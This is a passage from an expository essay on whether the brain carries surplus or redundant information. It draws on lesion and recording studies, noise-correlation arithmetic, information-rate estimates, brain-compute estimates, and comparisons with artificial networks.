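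Silencing one region at a time can also miss regions that can substitute for each other. Suppose an animal turns left if either region A or region B signals "left", and both normally do. Silencing either region alone has no effect, but silencing both stops the animal from turning left. An experimenter who tested them only separately would conclude that neither was needed, although the animal needs at least one of them to make the turn.

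Much of the widespread activity is probably feedback. Once a mouse starts to move, its brain receives sensory signals from its body and internal copies of the commands sent to its muscles. These signals differ between left and right movements, so neurons that receive them will seem to carry information about the choice, even though they did not help make it. The animal may still need the feedback to adjust the movement or to learn which action earned the reward. In the network built by Mizes and colleagues, the part that represents the striatum can learn a sequence only because it receives this feedback.

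The activity may also matter for learning, which a test on a fully trained animal would not reveal. *Activity in Barrel Cortex Related to Trace Eyeblink Conditioning* provides unusually direct evidence because it compares what neurons in one region signal with what the animal needs. The animals learned that a touch on one whisker would be followed, after a short gap, by something that made them blink, and they began to blink in advance. As they learned, activity in the barrel cortex changed during the later part of the touch and during the gap.

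The animals needed the activity during the touch to learn to blink, but not to continue doing so afterwards. The activity during the gap appeared as the animals learned, and it tracked their progress, but they could learn and perform the blink without it. This makes it one of the better candidates for surplus processing. The researchers suggest, however, that it might help store something other than the blink, such as knowledge about the touch that the animal could use in another situation. To find out, they would need to test what else the animals had learned and whether that depended on the activity during the gap.

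### Words and faces after surgery on one side

Researchers can test more complicated abilities in people than in rodents. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by removing part of the cortex on one side, including regions on the underside of the brain that help to recognise words, faces and objects. The question here is whether the other hemisphere can do the recognition work of both, rather than whether patients can detect anything on the blind side, as it was after hemispherectomy.

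*Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* found that it can do so only partly. As a group, people who had lost these regions on one side in childhood were worse at recognising faces and objects, but not words. The researchers point out that most people rely mainly on the left hemisphere to recognise words but use both to recognise faces and objects. Someone who needs only one hemisphere for reading may lose little when the other is damaged.

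This is a good explanation for patients who had surgery on the right. Those who had surgery on the left lost the side that normally specialises in words, so their right hemisphere presumably had to take on an unusual job. They were less accurate across the recognition tasks than a comparison group of left-sided patients, while patients who had surgery on the right showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that the extra load on the right hemisphere may have reduced its performance at everything. If so, the right hemisphere had the potential to recognise words but not much spare capacity for doing so.

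Age makes it hard to generalise from these patients. The hemispheres specialise during childhood, and a young brain may be able to shift word processing to the right hemisphere before that hemisphere has fully specialised in other tasks. *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex* follows children after this kind of surgery to see where their word and face regions develop, on the assumption that a child's brain can reorganise more than an adult's. Successful reading after childhood surgery is therefore weak evidence that an adult's left-hemisphere word region is redundant.

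*Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* studied 64 patients with damage to the same part of the brain and found that even damage on one side tended to impair recognition of words, faces and objects together. The researchers argue that the two hemispheres share much of this work, so one can partly compensate for damage to the other, and that the same amount of damage does more harm when it is spread across both. This is closer to redundancy than anything in blindsight, because the two sides do similar jobs. But patients with damage on only one side still recognise things less accurately or less efficiently, so the damaged side was contributing something before the damage.

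## Recordings of what neurons carry and what animals use

Researchers can learn whether an animal needs a part of its brain by removing that part, but not how much of the information there the animal was using. To estimate this, they decode the stimulus from recordings of neurons, as others have done with brain scans, and compare the decoder's accuracy with the animal's. If the decoder is much more accurate, the animal seems not to use some of the information its neurons carry.

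Comparing the information neurons carry with what an animal uses can easily be unfair. A few recorded neurons may carry only a fraction of their region's information, which makes the region seem less informative than it is. But an experimenter decoding the recordings has advantages that the animal lacks. The experimenter knows exactly which stimuli can appear, can count every spike (a brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends), and has many labelled examples of how the neurons responded to each stimulus.

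### Single neurons that rival a monkey

Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, made the comparison in MT, the monkey equivalent of hMT+. Three monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots for two seconds. Most dots appeared at random, but a small percentage moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the monkeys looked at one of two lights to report which direction. For each neuron, the experimenters found the direction, speed and position it responded to best, then used these in the monkey's task.

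To work out how well a neuron could do the task, Britten and colleagues imagined pairing it with an otherwise identical neuron that preferred the opposite direction. Their method amounts to drawing one spike count at random from trials with motion in the neuron's preferred direction and another from trials with motion in the opposite direction. The answer is correct if the count for the preferred direction is higher. One neuron would have been right 99% of the time when 12.8% of the dots moved together, and 51% of the time when only 0.8% did. They set the threshold at 82% correct, which the neuron reached when 4.4% of the dots moved together and the monkey reached at 6.1%.

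Across 216 neurons, the neuron's threshold averaged only 1.19 times the monkey's, and for about half of them the two performances were statistically indistinguishable. Some neurons did far better or worse than the monkey. One neuron's threshold was 4.7% when the monkey's was 13.0%, and another's was 27.0% when the monkey's was 3.1%.

The monkeys did no better than single MT neurons, which is odd because hundreds or thousands of these neurons probably carry signals relevant to the task. A simulation that added up the responses of 16 neurons with independent noise had a threshold about a quarter of the monkeys'. At face value, the monkeys did not use most of the information MT carried.

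Neurons do not always match the animal's performance this closely. In *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* (2022), monkeys judged whether overlapping patterns moved as one or slid across each other. MT neurons were on average less sensitive than the monkeys, and only the most sensitive neurons matched or beat them. By contrast, Farbodkia, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *How noise correlations impact the amount of information in superior colliculus*, cite recordings in which neurons in the colliculus distinguished targets from distracters better than the monkey did.

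Two seconds is also much longer than mice need to judge the orientation of stripes. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that mice reached their best performance in less than 100 milliseconds. When the stripes were barely visible, single V1 neurons fired too rarely and unreliably to indicate the orientation, but combining neurons quickly helped. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* estimates that mice need about 80 milliseconds of activity in the visual cortex to tell two patterns apart, and most neurons fire one spike or none in that time.

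If noise averages out over time as it does across independent samples, cutting the time available from two seconds to 80 milliseconds, a factor of 25, makes a neuron five times less sensitive. Pooling 25 independent neurons would make up the difference. Neurons that seem surplus in a slow judgement may therefore be needed for a quick one.

### When extra neurons add little

The monkeys may not have been wasting much if their MT neurons mostly carried the same information. One way to measure this is to add up the information each neuron carries on its own and subtract what they carry together:

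redundancy = I(X₁; Y) + … + I(X_N; Y) − I(X₁, …, X_N; Y).

Here Y is an outcome (such as the direction of motion), X₁ to X_N are the neurons' responses, and I is the information, in bits, that the responses carry about Y.

Suppose a coin toss decides the outcome and two neurons each copy the toss. Each neuron carries 1 bit, but together they still carry only 1, so the redundancy is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. Suppose instead that each neuron copies its own coin, and the outcome is "yes" if exactly one coin lands heads (an exclusive-or). Neither neuron alone carries any information about the outcome, but the two together determine it, so the redundancy is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An animal that lost one neuron of the first pair could still determine the outcome from the other, but an animal that lost one neuron of the second pair could only guess.

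Two neurons can duplicate information even when their redundancy is zero. Suppose an outcome has two parts. Both neurons carry the first part, and the second part is the exclusive-or of two other signals, one in each neuron. Each neuron alone carries 1 bit about the outcome and together they carry 2, because the bit they duplicate is offset by the bit that can only be read from both.

Real neurons are noisy, and some of their noise is shared. The noise correlation between two neurons, ρ, measures how closely their responses to the same stimulus rise and fall together from trial to trial. Take N equally good neurons with the same ρ between every pair. Averaging their responses leaves the signal unchanged but multiplies the variance of the noise by (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. It therefore multiplies sensitivity (d′) by

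√[N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)].

| Neurons averaged | Gain in sensitivity, independent noise | Gain in sensitivity, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.1 |

With ρ = 0.1, the gain cannot exceed 1/√0.1, or about 3.2, however many neurons the brain averages. An animal that lost 90 of 100 such neurons would lose only about a quarter of its sensitivity.

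Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons and found an average correlation of 0.12 between their firing rates, which would limit the gain from pooling to a factor of 2.9. The remaining difference between one neuron and a pool could disappear if the monkey also used signals from neurons poorly suited to the task. When Britten and colleagues added such neurons to their simulation, a randomly chosen single neuron had more than twice the monkeys' threshold, and the thresholds of larger pools fell towards the monkeys'. On this explanation, the monkeys matched single neurons because the experimenters had fitted the task to each neuron and the other neurons added little new information.

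### Recordings from thousands of neurons

The pooling calculation assumes that the brain averages the neurons' responses, but a better method can remove some of the shared noise. Suppose two neurons prefer opposite directions, and a fluctuation adds three spikes to both. The difference between their spike counts stays the same, so the fluctuation doesn't affect a brain that subtracts one count from the other.

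The brain can't remove noise that looks exactly like a change in the stimulus. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (2018) explains why some noise of this kind is unavoidable. The cortex gets its input from a smaller population of neurons and inherits their noise along with their signals. If noise makes the input match what slightly rotated stripes would produce, adding more cortical neurons won't reveal the mistake.

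Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for the effects of such noise in V1. They recorded about 330 neurons at a time while mice watched faint drifting stripes. The information about direction grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise, it grew in proportion. They described the growth with the formula

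I_N = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞),

where I_N is the information in N neurons, c is what each neuron would add if there were no limit, and I∞ is the ceiling.

They estimated that tens of thousands of the hundreds of thousands of neurons in V1 carry 95% of the maximum. By the formula, half the maximum takes only a nineteenth as many, so if 38,000 neurons carried 95%, 2,000 would carry half. This is a lot of redundancy, but much less than simple averaging would imply. Information in this sense is proportional to the square of d′, so with ρ = 0.1 the average of just 171 neurons would carry 95% of the most that averaging could achieve. Most of the shared noise in V1 is therefore probably the kind that a good method can remove. However, the estimate extrapolates a long way from 330 neurons.

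Carsen Stringer and Marius Pachitariu recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), the neurons' combined activity was enough to distinguish black-and-white stripes that differed in orientation by as little as 0.3 degrees, about a hundred times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. Stringer concludes that processing elsewhere in the brain limits the mice's performance, rather than the information that reaches the visual cortex.

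The size of the gap depends on the behavioural test. Kafashan and colleagues cite thresholds for mice as low as 6.6 degrees and as high as 30 to 40 degrees, which would make the neurons between 22 and about 130 times better than the mice. The gap also depends on how many neurons the experimenters record. Using only the few hundred neurons from one of their own sessions, Kafashan and colleagues calculated a threshold of about 15 degrees, well within the range for mice. Pachitariu suspects that other studies found a closer match between neurons and behaviour because they recorded fewer neurons.

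The larger recordings seriously weaken the argument that animals perform only about as well as single neurons because a whole region carries little more information than one neuron. They don't rule out a limit on the information a region carries, since that limit may be finer than 0.3 degrees. MT in monkeys could also differ from V1 in mice. But if the mouse's visual cortex really carries this much information, either the mouse can't extract it or some other use of vision depends on it.

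A threshold of 0.3 degrees also overstates the precision a mouse could easily use. It comes from a computer analysis of one kind of picture, whereas a mouse has to recognise an edge whatever its size, brightness and position, and often while running. A way of reading V1 that works in all those conditions will probably be less precise in any one of them.

### How few neurons an animal can notice

Experimenters can also create a signal in a known number of neurons and see whether the animal responds. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex, then made a single neuron fire a short burst of spikes. This induced a response on about 5% of trials on average. The effect varied greatly between neurons, and apparently inhibitory neurons had stronger but less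 consistent effects.

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, controlled the number of neurons more precisely. They used light to make chosen neurons in the upper layers of the barrel cortex fire about ten spikes each, and rewarded mice with sugar water for licking in response. The mice began to notice at about 14 neurons, where their rate of licking had risen 10% of the way from its lowest level to its highest, and it reached 90% of the way by about 37 neurons. The surrounding neurons became less active as the stimulation increased, but the only reliable predictor of whether the mice would lick was the number of chosen neurons that fired.

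The finding that 37 neurons are enough is better evidence that the brain can detect most signals in this region than that the thousands of other neurons there are unnecessary. The experimenters activated different groups of neurons within a session, so the mouse couldn't rely on one particular group. A brain that responds to almost any 37 neurons must be monitoring far more than 37. The mouse also only had to give a yes/no answer, which can convey at most one bit, so the result doesn't show that 37 neurons would be enough for a more complex task.

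In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron could improve a rat's detection of touch. They concluded that inhibitory neurons and responsive neurons in the deep layers influence detection more than others. Dalgleish and colleagues stimulated excitatory neurons in the upper layers, which may be why their mice needed more than one active neuron.

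Because the animals are trained, these experiments measure what an animal can learn to notice, which may be much more than it normally uses. Between sessions, the mice's rate of licking in response to stimulation of small groups of neurons rose from 17% to 28%, and it improved about as much when the experimenters switched to different neurons. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* (2013) describes a larger change in monkeys. Over a few thousand trials, they learned to detect a current in the visual cortex about a tenth as strong as they first needed. Mice can also learn to use artificial activity in regions far from the senses. In *Optoception* (2022), some detected a single pulse of light in the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure involved in reward.

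An animal that can detect activity in a brain region doesn't necessarily need that region. Mice can notice a few dozen active neurons in the barrel cortex, yet Hong and colleagues' mice could still find a pole with a whisker after losing the part of the barrel cortex that served that whisker.

### What precision costs

If so much information goes unused, one might expect evolution to have removed it to save energy. In 1961 the British vision scientist Horace Barlow proposed a similar idea, that the senses recode their signals to remove redundancy, meaning anything predictable from the other signals. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, for example, so an eye that signals only the differences can send the same picture with fewer spikes.

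In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow still thought redundancy was important, but he no longer thought the brain dealt with it mainly to compress signals. The cortex has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, which would be strange if the aim were compression. Animals also learn from predictable patterns which things usually go together, so a brain that only discarded those patterns would lose useful knowledge. Barlow's revised view makes it less surprising that many neurons carry overlapping signals, but it doesn't explain why mice would need to know an orientation to within 0.3 degrees.

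Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, tested how an energy shortage affects V1. They gave male mice less food for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15% less, and then let them eat their fill before each recording. Neurons in V1 used 29% less energy on the currents that excite them. Other changes made the neurons easier to excite, so they fired as often as in well-fed mice, but those changes also made their responses more variable. Each neuron responded to a 32% wider range of orientations.

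A computer could distinguish outdoor scenes from scenes of the home cage equally well using either group's neurons, but it was worse at distinguishing similar scenes using those of the underfed mice. The underfed mice also performed differently in a task where mice had to swim towards a striped pattern with the right orientation to find a hidden platform. They did as well as the others when the wrong pattern's orientation differed by 10 degrees, but worse when it differed by 7.5. At 5 degrees, both groups did poorly and did not differ significantly.

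Raising the underfed mice's leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, brought the precision of their V1 neurons back to normal. This makes it unlikely that the loss was just damage from hunger. It is less clear that precision fell because it takes a lot of energy to maintain. The mice saved energy by weakening the connections between neurons, and the poorer coding may have been an unavoidable side effect. The result may not apply to all mice, since *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (2024) reports that males and females save energy in different ways when food is scarce.

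Reducing shared noise can also take energy. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* (2024) uses a model of a cortical area to argue that a network with little energy available can adapt by devoting less energy to reducing noise correlations. Some redundancy may therefore remain because removing it would take more energy than the benefit justifies.

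The underfed mice did worse at distinguishing orientations 7.5 degrees apart, which is hard to explain if V1 can normally distinguish orientations 0.3 degrees apart. Even when its neurons respond to a 32% wider range, V1 should still carry plenty of information about the larger difference. Perhaps the mice's brains use information from V1 so inefficiently that any loss there affects their choices, or perhaps underfeeding also affected the regions that read V1. In either case, the extra information that a computer can find in V1 didn't protect the mice when the neurons there became less precise.

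### Whether other tasks need the extra precision

The obvious reply to any claim of surplus is that the animal uses the information for something else. Kafashan and colleagues provide good evidence for this reply for neurons. When they chose the neurons that best distinguished one pair of directions, about 30% of those recorded carried 90% of the information about that pair. The same neurons carried only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair, and choosing neurons to do well across all directions was no better than choosing them at random. Losing most of the recorded neurons would therefore mean little loss of information for a mouse that only ever had to make one distinction, but a large loss for one that has to judge every direction.

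A brain can also carry information that the current task doesn't need but another task does. Britten and colleagues tested 86 neurons again while the monkey got its reward just for keeping its eyes still, so the dots no longer mattered. The neurons distinguished the directions as well as before, and the monkey used the same kind of signal whenever the task required it.

The extra *precision* is much harder to explain in this way. Having many directions to judge explains why a mouse needs many neurons, but not why it would need to know any one orientation a hundred times more finely than it can report. Speed doesn't explain the whole gap either. If noise averages out over time, a mouse that looked for a tenth as long would have a threshold √10 times higher, which raises 0.3 degrees only to about 1 degree. Faint or cluttered scenes would raise the threshold further. The brain might also combine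 the precise orientations of many edges to recognise a surface or a shape, even if the mouse couldn't report any one of them accurately. That is plausible, but the recordings of striped patterns don't test it.

The behavioural threshold may also be too high. Britten and colleagues' monkeys learned the basic task in about two weeks, but took about four more to reach a stable threshold, and another three to five months to do as well when the position, speed or direction changed. If MT already carried the information at the start, comparing neurons with behaviour in the first month would have shown a large surplus of unused information that later shrank. Mice with less practice may also be able to use more of what their visual cortex carries than the tests suggest, so a hundredfold gap is better treated as an upper estimate.

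## Estimates from information rates, energy and artificial systems

A mouse's visual cortex seems to carry far more detail than the mouse can report. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) make a similar comparison for a whole person, estimating that the senses gather about a billion bits per second while people turn information into behaviour at about 10. Meister complains in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that neuroscientists have hardly discussed this ratio of 100 million.

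### Ten bits a second

A very good typist copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so at five letters per word the typist conveys

2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s.

Slow finger movements could explain this figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats of memory. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One champion looked at a cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A shuffled pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or about 17.7 bits per second.

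| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated an even lower rate, 3 to 4 bits per second, for selecting and prioritising information. "Ten" is therefore a rough average of quite different numbers, but a factor of five either way makes little difference compared with 100 million.

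The figure of a billion bits per second comes from the eye. One cone, the light-sensitive cell used for colour and fine detail, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye add up to 1.6 billion. This sum treats every cone as a separate source, although neighbouring cones carry much of the same information about an ordinary scene. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites recordings from guinea pigs that suggest about 10 million for a human eye, so the ratio could be closer to a million.

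Even a ratio of 100 million doesn't show that any of the input is surplus. Suppose a smoke alarm takes one 8-bit reading of the air every second and goes off once in ten years. If p is the chance of an alarm in any one second, its output carries about p log₂(e/p), or 0.00000009, bits per second. The alarm therefore takes in nearly 100 million times as much information as it gives out. It could probably take readings less often, but nobody could design it to take only the reading that will set it off.

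Zheng and Meister doubt the value of implants that send raw images into a blind person's eye, because the person will only ever use a few bits per second. They would rather have a computer describe the scene in speech. But the computer still has to analyse the whole image to find the few things worth mentioning, so the extra work has moved from the brain to the computer.

### What the rate leaves out

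Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister's estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would produce "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and J. A. Pruszynski published a reply in Nature Neuroscience, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Cook's *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) cites the reply as an example of the resistance that Zheng and Meister expected.

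Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but interprets it as the speed at which people choose what to do. Someone solving a Rubik's cube may choose a turn only a few times per second, but to make each turn they have to position their fingers, keep their grip and correct the movement by touch. None of this counts towards the rate, because it doesn't change which turn they make. Jiang thinks that practised routines, the spinal cord, feedback from the senses and the mechanics of the body handle these details. On this view, much of the nervous system's work is carrying out the chosen actions.

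It is hard to say how much bodily control would add. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, measured ten times per second (14 × log₂10 × 10). This estimate is too high because joints move together and their next positions are usually easy to predict from their last ones.

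Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, measured the information rate of one small part of bodily control. Eleven people used a joystick to follow a target moving along a line. Lam and Zénon separated the corrections people made when the target moved unexpectedly from the movements they could plan by predicting its path. The corrections alone took between 1 and 12 bits per second, with the highest rates for the least predictable targets.

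Steering in one dimension can therefore use as much information as typing. People walking over rough ground correct many joints at once, but the experiment doesn't show whether the rates for separate corrections add up. If they did, 100 simultaneous corrections might use a total of 1,000 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's figure would then be far too low as a measure of everything people do, but the cones' capacity would still be more than a million times that total.

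The estimate also assumes that the task is fixed. It counts the different things a typist might type next, but not the other things the typist might do instead, such as answering the phone or catching a falling cup. Picking one task out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, so even three switches per second would add no more than 30 bits per second. However, the brain may need far more machinery to be ready for all 1,000 tasks than this low rate implies.

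Zheng and Meister similarly suggest that many of the brain's neurons may be there to redirect information whenever the task changes. Making a cup of tea involves 45 short subtasks, and a driver who glances from the road to the mirror to the speedometer needs different information each time. They also point out that laboratory animals usually repeat one simple choice thousands of times, which would make this machinery very difficult to see.

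### A billion neurons for simple decisions

Zheng and Meister are most puzzled by the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps with planning and decisions. It has about a billion neurons, and they think it could do its job with far fewer. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons makes simple perceptual decisions much as monkeys do. AlexNet, an artificial neural network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using 650,000 units. A fruit fly can fly, find food, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons, roughly 1/5,000 of the number in the prefrontal cortex.

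These comparisons are a good reason to doubt that any single decision needs a billion neurons, but they are much less informative about a brain that has to make many kinds of decision. If each of 1,000 tasks needed its own network the size of AlexNet, the total would be 650 million units, equivalent to most of the neurons in a prefrontal cortex. This calculation shows how quickly an apparent surplus can shrink as the number of tasks grows, but it isn't an estimate of what people need, because real tasks probably share circuits.

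A fly may also manage without the kind of decision-making that the prefrontal cortex supports. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), which maps the wiring of a fly's brain and nerve cord, contrasts two theories of how animals choose actions. In the classical theory, a central executive in the brain selects them. In the other, direct connections between sensing and action produce behaviour without an executive. If flies rely mainly on such connections, their small brains don't show that a flexible general-purpose decision-maker could be equally small.

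Flies also show a mismatch between neurons and behaviour. Using published measurements of how a tethered fly steers when its surroundings rotate, Zheng and Meister calculated that its steering conveyed 0.62 bits per second. A single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about 100 times as much information about that kind of motion. Steering is only one thing a fly does, and a free-flying fly may convey more. Still, this gap can be large even in an animal with few neurons to spare, so the human gap is weak evidence that people have more neurons than they need.

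### Does a small stroke rule out redundancy?

Zheng and Meister reject the obvious explanation that the extra neurons are spares. Many types of neuron in the fly exist as a single pair, one on each side of the brain. In the primate retina, one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with very little overlap. A small stroke in the visual cortex can destroy sight in part of the field, so the brain apparently has no backup for a very common injury.

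Blindsight is a partial exception to the last point, because other routes can take over a very few of V1's functions. Even so, monkeys needed about two months to recover accurate eye movements. Zheng and Meister are right that V1 has no duplicate elsewhere in the brain, although "abolish" is slightly too strong.

The stroke is poor evidence about redundancy *within* V1 because it kills neighbouring neurons together, including any that carry the same information. V1 could therefore contain a great deal of overlapping information, as the recordings by Kafashan and colleagues suggest it does, and still have no protection against a stroke. This overlap would help if scattered neurons died with age.

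Zheng and Meister also argue that the brain doesn't need large numbers of neurons to average out noise, because a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex can distinguish two stimuli as well as the monkey can. That finding comes from the experiment by Britten and colleagues, but one of the more likely explanations for it is overlap between neurons.

### Fifty terabytes of storage

Zheng and Meister make a separate comparison for memory. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If the strength of each synapse can store 5 bits, the total is 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or roughly 50 terabytes.

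They then estimate how much information could enter the brain. The human genome has 3 billion bases at 2 bits each, or about 0.8 gigabytes, even if every base helps to specify the brain. Someone who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would add less than 4 gigabytes. The brain could therefore store about 10,000 times more than the 5 gigabytes it might receive. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has plenty of room for inefficient storage or "massive redundancy", which is a little surprising given how firmly they reject redundancy among neurons.

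The figure for learning may be too low, since it comes largely from people memorising digits and cards. Jiang describes learning to ride a bicycle as a long process of making errors, sensing them and correcting them, using sight, balance and the position of the body. Zheng and Meister address a related objection, that experience shapes the visual system unconsciously. They reply that when kittens were raised among vertical stripes, their visual cortex adapted to orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But even if people learned at 1,000 bits per second throughout their lives, they would take in only about 400 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the estimated capacity.

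The larger problem is that a brain may need far more synapses than it would take to store a description of them. Suppose a small circuit detects edges at one point in the visual field using 25 synapses. At 5 bits per synapse, 125 bits describe it completely. Detecting edges at a million points at once takes a million copies of the circuit, with 25 million synapses and a nominal capacity of 125 million bits. By Zheng and Meister's method, all but 125 of those bits look unused, yet removing any copy would leave a point where the brain could not detect edges. Zheng and Meister describe this kind of copying in the human retina, which has millions of neurons but only about 100 types, repeated across the visual field.

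### How much computing would match a brain

Researchers have also tried to estimate how much computing the brain's abilities take. The best-known attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, including Meister, and considered four methods. He measured computing in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar step.

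- The mechanistic method asks how many operations it would take to simulate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. As a rough illustration, if each of 10¹⁴ synapses receives one spike per second and each spike takes between 1 and 100 operations to simulate, the total is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up from there.
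- The limit method starts from the brain's energy use. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that passes between parts of the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

Carlsmith relied mostly on the mechanistic method and found estimates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, a 10,000-fold range. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. He describes the numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

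Saying that a number of operations is enough for a task is a much weaker claim than saying that it is needed, and Carlsmith points out that it is also easier to establish. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes 999,999 additions, so a million operations are enough to find the sum. But the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations, which no one could discover just by counting the steps in the slower method.

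For the same reason, none of the four methods can measure surplus in the brain. A simulation that copies every neuron also copies any that do nothing useful, and the total includes the operations needed to simulate them. If many neurons do the same job, a computer could match the brain with fewer operations than the mechanistic method suggests. Carlsmith thinks the arguments for lower numbers are stronger than those for higher numbers, but this judgement is about computers and doesn't identify any part of the brain that a person could do without.

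*Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* (2026) gets a much larger number by treating individual molecules as computing units. The brain has about 10¹¹ cells, each with at least 10⁷ proteins and ribosomes. That gives 10¹⁸ units, so even one operation per unit per second would exceed the top of Carlsmith's range. But liver cells also contain many proteins and ribosomes, and most of what these molecules do is keep cells alive. Counting all their activity as computation makes it impossible to tell how much computation behaviour needs.

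Better estimates would require knowing what the brain's circuits are for. Carlsmith notes that neuroscientists mostly don't know this outside the systems closest to the senses and muscles, so they can't tell what a simulation could safely leave out. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything. The methods revealed patterns in the data but not how the chip processed information. If those methods can't explain a chip that engineers designed, failing to find a use for some brain activity is weak evidence that it has none.

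### What artificial systems add

Carlsmith's examples of tasks that a brain can do included writing software from an English description and solving new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. AI systems have since learned to do this kind of work, so neither neurons nor a body is necessary for it. It is much harder to infer from these systems how much of a programmer's brain is unnecessary for programming.

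Comparing a brain's size with that of a finished network ignores the learning that the brain has to do for itself. Training a network can take far more computing than running it. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but needed 10¹⁹ for its training. People also learn from less data. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a 20-year-old has encountered 30 million to 400 million words, between a thousand and a hundred thousand times fewer than a large language model trains on. Some of the brain's apparent surplus may let people learn from so little, though nobody has shown this.

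Xie and Alanwar's own experiments illustrate what can happen when a system uses only what its task requires. They tested robot controllers that receive camera images and a written instruction. In some scenes, the layout of the objects was enough to identify the task during training, so the instruction was redundant. In another scene, only the instruction identified the task. One controller followed the instruction on 97% of trials in the scene where it needed it, but never carried out a changed instruction in the scenes where the layout had been enough. Another type of controller, given changed instructions in those same scenes, followed them on 28% of trials and completed neither the original task nor the new one on 42%.

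Ignoring the instruction did not hurt the first controller's performance in training, so a researcher who tested it only on familiar combinations would have concluded that the instruction was unnecessary. But the controller needed the instruction once it no longer matched the layout. Brains could keep overlapping sources of information for the same reason, since an animal's surroundings can change after it has learned. The second controller shows that the result depends on how designers train a system, so it would be rash to treat it as a general law about learning.

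### The cost of a brain

The best general argument against a large surplus is that brains use a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *The myth of the Bayesian brain*. An animal that could do everything it needed to with a smaller brain would need less food, so natural selection should remove neurons that do nothing useful.

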